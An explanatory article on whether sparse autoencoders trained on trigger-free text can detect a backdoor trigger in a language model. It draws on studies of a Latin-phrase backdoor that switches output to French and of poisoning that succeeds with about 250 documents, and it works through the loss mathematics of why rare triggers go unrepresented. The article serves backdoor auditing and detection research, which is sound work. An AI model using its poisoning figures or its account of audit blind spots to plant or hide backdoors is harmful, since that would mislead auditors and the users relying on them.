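# Whether sparse autoencoders trained on clean data can represent a backdoor's trigger

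## Backdoors, sparse autoencoders and what "clean" training data means

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like any other, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data with documents in which the payload follows the trigger.

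Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for backdoors in a model's internal activations rather than its outputs. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild those activations using only a few of its many thousands of units at a time. These units, called latents, often track something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. If one latent tracked the trigger, an auditor could in principle find the backdoor by reading through the latents. But an SAE learns only from the text its makers run through the model, and an auditor who does not know the trigger usually has no text that contains it. Whether the SAE can represent the trigger anyway depends a good deal on what "the trigger", "clean" text and "represent" mean.

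### One backdoor and its three parts

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless backdoor in a family of English-French language models. If an English prompt ends with the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. They trained this behavior by scattering 25,600 samples through the pretraining text, each an English passage containing the phrase, followed by a French continuation. The 8-billion-parameter model switched language on 98.9% of test passages.

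An attacker also wants the backdoor to stay inactive when the trigger is absent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often similar language-switching models kept to the same language when the prompt had no trigger, and how often they did so when it had a string resembling the trigger. The poisoned models scored well on both measures. An auditor who guesses a nearly correct phrase may therefore see nothing unusual.

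Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, mainly with activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and again with noise in place of the trigger, then copied a single internal activation from the first run into the second and measured how much of the French output returned. They found that the computation had three parts.

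- **Recognising the trigger.** In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) gather the nine tokens of the phrase into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Scrambling the tokens brings the heads' contributions close to zero, but shuffling whole words matters much less: five of the six word orders work at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order works about 70% of the time.
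- **Carrying the signal forward.** Through the middle layers the signal sits at that last position, and no component adds to it. Simple classifiers for telling French from English label the text as English for most of this stretch, yet corrupting the activation at that position removes the French output.
- **Producing the payload.** The feed-forward block of the final layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and accounts for roughly 62% of the causal effect.

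Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that separates natural French from natural English. They make this claim cautiously because the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, and the patching results are stronger evidence.

They also argue that any triggered behaviour has to detect the trigger, pass a signal along and redirect the output. That seems right as a description of the task, though the detailed evidence comes from one phrase in one model. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same family of models. In *LLM Forensics*, they caution that backdoors involving tool use or more diffuse aims may route information through different positions.

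Ordinary text exercises a backdoor's three parts to very different degrees, so we should ask whether an SAE represents each part, not whether it represents "the backdoor" as a whole. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most when the context is already in French or German. The Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined) was between 0.18 and 0.43 across model sizes, against less than 0.01 expected by chance. The payload therefore reuses some of the same heads that ordinary French or German text activates.

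An SAE trained without the Latin phrase can still learn many latents for French. Finding them shows an auditor that the model has learned French. Recognizing the phrase has no such counterpart in ordinary text, except perhaps the model's general processing of Latin-looking words. The carried signal is a less clear case, since the French-English classifiers missed it but other ordinary text might still activate the same directions. An SAE trained on clean data may represent the payload but not the trigger, and a study that reports only "backdoor-related features" can obscure this difference. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful payloads use existing circuits in the same way.

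### How a sparse autoencoder works

The case for SAEs starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this version at length. Because there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap. Recovering the features is still possible if only a few are present at once, and SAEs are designed to exploit this.

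Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, and an SAE with $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix with one row per latent, $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

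$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. What the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over a large number of tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting its weight.

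There are three common ways to enforce sparsity:

- An L1 model uses the penalty above, which charges for every unit of activation and so drives weak latents to zero, though it also shrinks the ones that stay active.
- A TopK model keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term.
- A JumpReLU model gives each latent a threshold, outputs zero below it and the unchanged value above it, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

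The average number of latents active per token is the SAE's L0. Some latents stop firing altogether during training, and researchers call these dead.

The loss contains only what the training tokens contain, and this is the source of the whole difficulty. Suppose, as a simplification, that the trigger adds a fixed direction $t$ to the activation with strength $a$, so that a triggered token has the activation $x + a\,t$ in place of $x$. If no training token is triggered, the term $a\,t$ appears nowhere in the loss, and training gives no latent any push towards picking it up. The trained encoder still does something when a triggered prompt eventually arrives. Writing $w_i$ for the encoder row of latent $i$, the input to that latent changes by

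$$a\,(w_i \cdot t)$$

A latent whose encoder row points partly along $t$ will receive a larger input and may fire. Whether any latent fires this way depends on what the SAE happened to learn from other text.

### What "clean" can mean

Writers use "clean" for at least three situations, and the same result can mean different things in each.

In the simplest case, someone trains an SAE on the backdoored model's activations on trigger-free text. The model has already learned to recognise the trigger, but nothing in the text activates the features it uses to do so. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, distinguishes the features of a model from the features of a dataset. If a concept is missing from the SAE's training text, the model's feature still exists, but the SAE does not find it. The lack of a trigger latent in such an SAE is therefore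 no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

An SAE can also be trained on the model before it is backdoored. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, using published SAEs for each model family. Its method runs identical triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, then selects the latents whose activations shift most. The SAE's training text could even have included the trigger phrase without harm, because the phrase had no special effect on the model at the time. If poisoning later creates a new direction for the trigger, the older SAE cannot have learned it. Comparing the two models can reveal existing latents that the backdoor uses, but those may well belong to the payload. Further training can also shift a model's activations in general, so the old SAE may fit the new model less well for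 reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

The remaining case is an ordinary pretraining corpus that contains the trigger very rarely. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of about 260 billion training tokens. Antoun and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 4 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would contain, on average, about four of the 250 documents. Such a corpus isn't clean in the strict sense, but an SAE trained on that sample would have very few examples of the trigger to learn from.

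An auditor usually faces the trigger-free case. An outside auditor has the suspect model's weights and public text, and an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden has every reason to choose a trigger that people don't type by accident. An auditor who also has the developer's original training corpus is in the rare-trigger case instead. The pre-backdoor SAE is available mainly to someone checking a modified copy of a public model whose original already has a published SAE. Even then, the comparison on triggered prompts requires knowing the trigger.

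In the strict sense, a clean-trained dictionary is one whose training text contained no triggered examples. Antoun and colleagues describe their trigger-free condition as an approximation of a blind audit. The approximation is reasonable, but they knew the trigger and could make sure the text did not contain it. A real auditor cannot filter out an unknown phrase, so the auditor's text would be clean only by luck, and the auditor could not certify that it was.

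### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The strongest of the three claims is that the dictionary has a latent dedicated to the trigger, which fires when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise. Researchers can test this by measuring the latent's recall, the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and its precision, the share of its firings that come from triggered prompts. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Antoun and colleagues included ordinary requests to translate into French in their comparison text, because a latent that fires on those as well as on the Latin phrase may only be tracking translation.

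A much weaker claim is that some latent happens to fire on the trigger. This is not surprising with tens of thousands of latents, since encoder rows can overlap with the trigger direction by accident. It is also of limited use in a blind audit. People usually work out what a latent means by reading the text that activates it most strongly, and if the corpus contains no trigger, those examples will all be about something else. The latent might be labeled "Latin mottoes" or "ends of formal titles", and nobody would investigate it further. Someone who already has triggered prompts can find the latent easily but has less need of it.

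The last claim is that the trigger still produces the payload when the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the model's activation during text generation. This doesn't require a dedicated latent, because several latents might carry the signal together, and having a dedicated latent doesn't guarantee it. Two of the SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained at layer 15 show how much results on these claims can differ, but both had triggered examples in their training text, so they provide no evidence about clean training.

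One of the two SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. It had a latent with a perfect F1 score for the French trigger, but with its reconstruction in place, the model switched to French on none of 100 triggered prompts. The other SAE reconstructed the output of the attention heads. Its best latent fired on 99% of triggered prompts, but only 21% of its firings came from them, so it was not specific to the trigger. With this SAE's reconstruction in place, the model still switched to French 97% of the time, probably because the signal was already in the residual stream and could bypass the part that the SAE replaced. Preserved behaviour is therefore strong evidence about an SAE only when the signal has to pass through it.

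None of the three claims shows that a particular latent causes the behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features from presence in the activations up to an explanation of what the network computes, and they place causal claims near the top because those require an intervention. The usual interventions for an SAE are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a latent to zero to check whether the payload disappears. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activations on an untriggered prompt to check whether the payload appears.

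Standard quality scores do not show whether an SAE preserves backdoor behaviour either. Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On one common measure, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by deleting the activation. On the measure they preferred, the modified model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures are averages over text, and if that text contains no trigger, an SAE could score very well on both measures while completely erasing the backdoor's signal.

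## How often a feature must appear before it earns a latent

### A trigger that never appears in training

If no token in the training text activates the trigger direction $t$, that direction adds nothing to the SAE's loss, however wide the dictionary or long the training run. Two backdoored models could produce the same activations on clean text but store the trigger in different directions. The same training procedure and random seed would then return the same SAE for both, so the SAE cannot depend on which direction the trigger uses.

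The argument can also be made algebraically. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the activations as $X = HV$. Each row of $X$ is the activation on one token, each row of $V$ is a feature direction, and $H$ lists how strongly each feature is present on each token. If a feature is never active, its column in $H$ contains only zeros, and we can replace its row in $V$ with any vector without changing $X$. No algorithm can therefore recover that direction from the data.

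A latent could still point along $t$ by luck, but this is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) calculated the odds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 73,728 random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The probability that any of them has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. The closest would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A trained dictionary isn't random, and the SAE may have learned a direction similar to $t$ for other reasons. For example, ordinary Latin text may have given it a latent for Latin words.

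All of this assumes that clean text never activates $t$, which may be false. The French trigger still works in most word orders, so the model doesn't require an exact match. "Magnificat" is also the name of a canticle, so ordinary writing about church music contains a third of the phrase. Partial matches like these might activate $t$ weakly. The near-trigger tests by Souly and colleagues don't rule this out, because they measured whether the model's output changed, and a weak signal along $t$ could be too small to produce the payload. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also leave traces in its activations on unrelated text, so clean data could carry some information about a backdoor in that way too.

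### What a latent gains by representing the trigger

Suppose the trigger does appear, and $t$ is active on a share $p$ of training tokens. To work out how much an SAE's loss falls when it uses one latent for $t$, we assume that $t$ has length 1 and always appears with strength $a$, that it doesn't overlap with anything else the SAE represents, and that the latent fires on exactly the right tokens.

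Without the latent, the SAE misses the whole of $a\,t$, which costs $a^2$ in squared error on each triggered token. With the latent active at value $z$, and the L1 penalty from the standard loss, the cost on that token is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Subtracting this from $a^2$ gives the saving on each triggered token, and multiplying by $p$ gives the average saving over all tokens:

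$$\text{gain} = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If $a$ is no larger than $\lambda/2$, the best value of $z$ is zero and the gain is zero too. (Some papers halve the squared error. Chen and colleagues do so, and the gain is then $p(a-\lambda)^2/2$, so a value of $\lambda$ from one paper may not fit another's formula.)

A positive gain isn't enough, because an SAE has a fixed number of latents and could use this one for something else. For example, it could split a common feature into two finer versions. If that feature is active on a share $q$ of tokens, and the split reduces the loss by $\delta$ each time, the alternative is worth $q\delta$. The trigger gets the latent only if

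$$p > \frac{q\,\delta}{(a - \lambda/2)^2}$$

Take $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$. Without the latent, a triggered token adds 100 to the loss. With it, the token adds 19 (1 in squared error and 18 in penalty), a reduction of 81. Suppose the competing feature is active on 1% of tokens ($q = 0.01$) and using the latent for it reduces the loss by only $\delta = 0.001$ each time. That lowers the average loss by $10^{-5}$ per token, so the trigger must appear on more than about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of tokens, or one in eight million, to lower it further. The reduction on each trigger is 81,000 times larger, but the competing feature can still lower the average loss more because it appears so much more often.

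These inputs are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on them. It rises in proportion to $\delta$, so an improvement of 0.01 instead of 0.001 would require the trigger to be ten times as common. It falls roughly with the square of the trigger's strength, from about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at $a = 5$ to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ at $a = 20$. A wider dictionary should also lower the threshold, since the best remaining refinements of common features become less valuable.

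By the same formula, a near-miss phrase in clean text that activates $t$ at a fifth of full strength ($a = 2$) saves 1 per token instead of 81. To justify a latent, near-misses would have to be 81 times as common as real triggers would. At a tenth of full strength, they save nothing, however common they are.

The formula changes a little for the other common types of SAE:

- In a JumpReLU model, the latent can output the full strength $a$ for a fixed penalty $\lambda_0$, and the gain is $p(a^2 - \lambda_0)$.
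- In a TopK model, the trigger latent takes one of the $k$ places and displaces the weakest latent that would otherwise have stayed on. If that one contributed strength $c$, the gain is $p(a^2 - c^2)$. When $k$ is small, the displaced latent is likely to be an important one, and $c$ is larger.

In both cases the gain remains proportional to $p$. The sparsity method affects how much the SAE reduces its loss on each triggered token, but the gain is still zero if the training data contains no triggered tokens.

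The threshold describes the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training may not find that dictionary. A trigger that appears more often than the threshold may therefore still lack a latent.

### From poisoning rates to token frequencies

Studies of backdoors usually report poisoning as a share of documents or of data, so we have to convert those shares before comparing them with the threshold. Antoun and colleagues trained some SAEs on text with roughly 0.02% triggered examples and others on an enriched mixture with roughly 1%. They trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens in contexts of 1,024 tokens, or about 3.9 million contexts. We assume that the percentages refer to contexts and that each triggered context contains the trigger once. The signal is at the last token of the trigger phrase, so we count each trigger as one active token.

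| Share of contexts with a trigger | Triggers in 4 billion tokens | Frequency per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | about 780 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1% | about 39,000 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The trigger is less than twice as common as the illustrative threshold at the lower rate and about 80 times as common at the higher rate. At the lower rate, it appears about once every 5 million tokens on average. Antoun and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 tokens, so at that rate only about one batch in 600 would contain a trigger.

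The estimate of 780 triggers assumes that 0.02% is a share of contexts. If it is a share of tokens, and triggered passages average 200 tokens, there would be about 4,000 triggers. But the share may cover the French and German triggers together. If the two are equally common, each would account for about 390 of the 780, or $1 \times 10^{-7}$ per token, slightly below the threshold.

The results are roughly what we would expect near a threshold. Antoun and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, varying the width, sparsity and activation site, and recorded the F1 score of the best trigger latent in each. At the lower rate, the median score was 0.32 for French and 0.70 for German, though the best SAE for each language reached 0.95. At the higher rate, which was fifty times the lower one, both medians were 1.00. Frequency made much less difference at layer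 26, where the median French score was 0.13 at both rates, although the best score rose from 0.30 to 0.87. This could be because the trigger direction is weaker or more entangled with French by that layer.

An actual attacker would have no reason to poison as much as 0.02% of the data, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to backdoor their models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

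The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays about the same as the corpus grows, so the trigger becomes less frequent and an SAE is less likely to learn a latent for it. The next table shows how many of 250 poisoned documents would be in the SAE's training data at each corpus size, if an auditor trains it on a random sample of 4 billion tokens from the original corpus.

| Model parameters | Tokens in corpus | Poisoned documents expected in the sample | Trigger frequency per token |
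|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 83 | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 25 | $6.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 7 | $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 4 | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The trigger's frequency is below the illustrative threshold by a factor of about six for the smallest model and more than 100 for the largest. Training the SAE on more of the corpus would not change $p$, because it would add triggers and ordinary text in the same proportion. If 250 poisoned documents were also enough to backdoor a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, a sample of 4 billion tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The SAE's training data would then be trigger-free, even though the auditor had access to the original data.

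The payload is much more common than the trigger. Poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, most of them gibberish. In the 260-billion-token corpus, that is a frequency of about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ per token, over ten times the illustrative threshold. An SAE trained on this corpus might therefore learn a latent for the gibberish state without learning one for the phrase that causes it. The French backdoor's payload is also more common than its trigger.

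A language model can learn a trigger from 250 documents even if an SAE can't. Souly and colleagues also poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through its training, at rates from 0.1% to 5%, and found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and very little on the rate. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and its best dictionary depends on an average over all tokens, so even when the trigger appears a few hundred times, the SAE can do better by using its latents for other features.

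Auditors are in a slightly better position if the attacker poisons fine-tuning data, because those datasets are much smaller. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, attack success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than the size of the dataset. An auditor with the fine-tuning set could train an SAE on text in which the trigger is far more common than in any pretraining corpus, but outside auditors will seldom have that set.

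### Tests on synthetic data

The threshold calculation assumes that features don't overlap and that training finds the best dictionary. Researchers can check how much these assumptions matter by making artificial activations from features they choose and seeing which of those features an SAE recovers.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. They trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible. BatchTopK chooses the largest latents across a whole batch instead of for each token, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between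 each true feature and the closest decoder direction.

In one version of the test, every feature appeared in 0.6% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for instance, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the other version, the frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. If each SAE recovered features strictly in order of frequency, TopK stopped at features present in about one sample in 1,100, and the others stopped at about one in 30 to 40.

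TopK provides the clearest evidence about frequency, because it succeeded when the features were equally common and failed on more than half of them when they weren't. The other three failed in both versions, so rarity can't fully explain their failures. Heavy overlap between features probably contributed, because random directions in 100 dimensions have cosine similarities of around 0.1 and 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had enough latents for every feature, so a shortage of latents wasn't the problem.

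The rarest synthetic feature was about 16 times as common as the backdoor trigger in the 0.02% condition, and about 3,000 times as common as the trigger in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus. The tests therefore suggest that the simple threshold is too optimistic for backdoors. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, which reduces overlap between features, and a trigger direction may be much stronger than the features around it, whereas no feature in the synthetic data was consistently strong. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified setup, because on real activations, TopK SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

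In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tracked a JumpReLU SAE during training on Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, against 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This helps explain how an SAE can do well on average while missing most features. The researchers suggest that an SAE can get most of its reconstruction by combining nearly random directions. If they are right, much of the loss can disappear before the SAE has learned any particular feature, and a rare trigger accounts for only a small part of what remains.

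### What a recovery guarantee requires

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE training method recovers every feature if the data meet certain conditions. These conditions show what goes wrong when a feature is rare.

One training method gives each latent a fixed negative bias that sets the share of tokens it fires on. At each step, the latent's weights move towards a weighted sum of the activations it fires on. Tokens containing a given feature pull the latent towards that feature, and other tokens pull it in other directions. If enough tokens contain the feature, the latent aligns with it in a few steps. Otherwise, the other directions grow faster and the latent ends up pointing in a different direction.

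The theorem therefore requires every feature's frequency to be within a factor of the most common feature's frequency, where the factor grows like a power of $\log n$ and $n$ is the number of features. The theorem doesn't specify the power, so it gives no cut-off for a particular model. With 100,000 features, the square of the logarithm is about 130. A trigger with frequency $2 \times 10^{-7}$ is 50,000 times rarer than a feature present on 1% of tokens, and a trigger that never appears fails the condition for any power.

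The guarantee also requires that, for any two features, only a small share of the tokens containing one also contain the other. The limit is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as the share approached that value. A trigger would probably break this condition even if it were common. If the model has a feature for Latin words, that feature is likely to be active almost every time the trigger is, and an SAE can't easily tell the two apart from examples where they always occur together. Many ordinary features in language models are also correlated, so the guarantee may not cover real activations in general.

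The conditions are sufficient, so a feature that doesn't meet them might still be recovered in practice. Chen and colleagues tested this by making half of the features in a synthetic dataset rarer than the other half. The basic method began to lose the rare features when they were less than about 0.3 times as common as the others. A more elaborate version, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target firing frequencies, so that some specialise in rarer features. It still recovered a good portion of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as common as the others. But the gap in frequency between a trigger and an ordinary feature is far larger than a factor of ten.

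The theory also gives a rough rule for matching latents to features. When a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, the latents most likely to learn it fire on a share between $p$ and $\sqrt{p}$. For a trigger at $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the upper end is about 0.045% of tokens. The rule assumes that all features are about equally common, so applying it to a single rare feature is a stretch. In their main experiments on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues set the groups' target firing rates between 0.1% and 10%, so even the group that fires least would fire too often to suit this trigger. They also tried a lowest target of 0.01%, which would fall inside the range. This made little difference to the reconstruction error as long as the highest target was high enough, but that error is averaged over all tokens and would hardly change even if the extra group had learned some very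 rare features.

In the theory, a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. The number of latents the theorem needs to guarantee recovery grows exponentially as a feature gets weaker, and in simulations both versions of the method recovered strong features more reliably than weak ones. This agrees with the threshold formula, in which the saving grows with the square of $a$. A trigger that produces a very large change in the activations could therefore earn a latent at a frequency where a weaker feature would not. Antoun and colleagues could have measured that strength directly, since they knew the phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure $a$, so can't work out how rare the trigger would have to be for the SAE to miss it.

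## What a wider dictionary adds

A wider dictionary should be able to represent rarer features, because its extra latents are less useful for common ones. How much rarer depends on the model and the text, and the best measurements come from an experiment Anthropic ran on one of its own models.

### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three used an L1 penalty and reconstructed the residual stream at the model's middle layer.

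To find out which concepts had a latent of their own, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names, some common in text and others rare. They ran a prompt naming each concept through the model and noted the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. For example, the description "mid-20th century physicists" would not single out Richard Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would narrowly qualify.

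They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count is crude because a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. For each SAE, the researchers found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent. That frequency was always slightly below the reciprocal of the number of live latents (those that still fired at the end of training). The next table gives that reciprocal, calculated from the shares of dead latents they reported.

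| Latents in the SAE | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 34 million | 12 million | $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The largest SAE was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, and its threshold was roughly 11 times lower. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents and found that the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They suggest a link to Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item in a population is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

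The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so when a rare element has no latent, this analysis can't show whether the SAE saw too little of it or Sonnet barely represents it. The second explanation is less likely for London's boroughs, which the researchers also examined. Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

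Rarity has a similar effect in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE latents to labelled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed such a bird. The paper attributes this to a lack of training examples.

### How wide a dictionary a trigger would need

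If triggers follow the same relation as elements and cities, a dictionary needs slightly fewer than 1/f live latents to have a 50% chance of containing a latent for a trigger with frequency f. The table gives this number for the trigger frequencies calculated earlier from the experiments of Antoun and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues.

| Trigger frequency per token | Where it arises | Live latents needed |
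|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1% of contexts triggered | about 100,000 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02% of contexts triggered | about 5 million |
| $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens | about 1 billion |

Only the middle estimate falls within the range that Templeton and colleagues measured. The first is for a dictionary about a tenth as wide as their smallest. The last is for a trigger about 85 times rarer than the threshold of their largest SAE, although they extrapolate the same way, writing that a concept seen once in a billion tokens should need on the order of a billion live latents.

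A dictionary of that size seems impractical. If the model's activations had 4,096 entries, the SAE's encoder and decoder would have about 8 trillion weights, over 600 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model under audit. If only 35% of latents stayed alive, as in the 34-million-latent SAE, the dictionary would have to start with nearly 3 billion latents.

A wider dictionary would also need far more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Nobody has established that number of examples. If it were 1,000, learning a trigger with a frequency of $10^{-9}$ would require a trillion tokens, nearly four times the size of the whole corpus.

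The relation may also overestimate or underestimate the dictionary size a trigger needs. A trigger could need fewer latents than a city does because it may change the activations much more strongly, and the saving from a latent grows with the square of that strength. But a word count probably understates how often a concept's latent is useful. Sonnet's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on descriptions of the bridge in other languages, which a search for the English name would miss. A trigger that is a fixed Latin phrase has no such variants. If the concepts' true frequencies were several times higher than the counts, a trigger would need a dictionary several times wider than the table gives.

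### When common features take the new latents

Some of the new latents in a wider SAE split features that the smaller SAE already has, although the relation suggests that each new live latent goes to the next rarest concept. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent SAE, two more specific ones in the 4-million-latent SAE, and eleven in the 34-million-latent SAE. The wider SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes that had no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest one, so the added latents represented both new concepts and finer versions of old ones.

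Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing up a budget. Feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens. If the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents, the loss each time it appears is $L_i(n_i)$. The SAE has $N$ latents in total, and the best dictionary is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

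If every feature is either present or absent, one latent fully represents each feature. The best dictionary with $N$ latents therefore gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, and widening it adds rarer features strictly in order of frequency. Templeton and colleagues observed something close to this.

Other features vary continuously, as a colour feature might around a circle of hues. An SAE can represent the whole circle roughly with a few latents or more precisely with many, each covering a narrow range of hues. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, until there were dozens.

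This can leave a trigger without a latent. Suppose the colour feature is active on 1% of tokens and its loss with $n$ latents is $1/(n+1)$, so the first latent reduces it from 1 to 1/2 and the second to 1/3. The trigger is active on $2 \times 10^{-7}$ of tokens, and a single latent reduces its loss from 1 to 0. Adding a latent for either feature reduces the average loss by that feature's frequency times the fall in its own loss.

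| Where the next latent goes | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|
| Colour, 1st latent | $5.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Colour, 10th latent | $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Colour, 100th latent | $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Colour, 223rd latent | $2.002 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Trigger, 1st latent | $2.000 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Colour, 224th latent | $1.98 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The SAE assigns 223 latents to colour before it assigns one to the trigger. If it had a thousand features like colour, it would assign 223,000 latents to them first. A trigger ten times as strong would reduce the loss 100 times as much each time it appeared, and the SAE would assign it a latent after assigning only 21 to colour.

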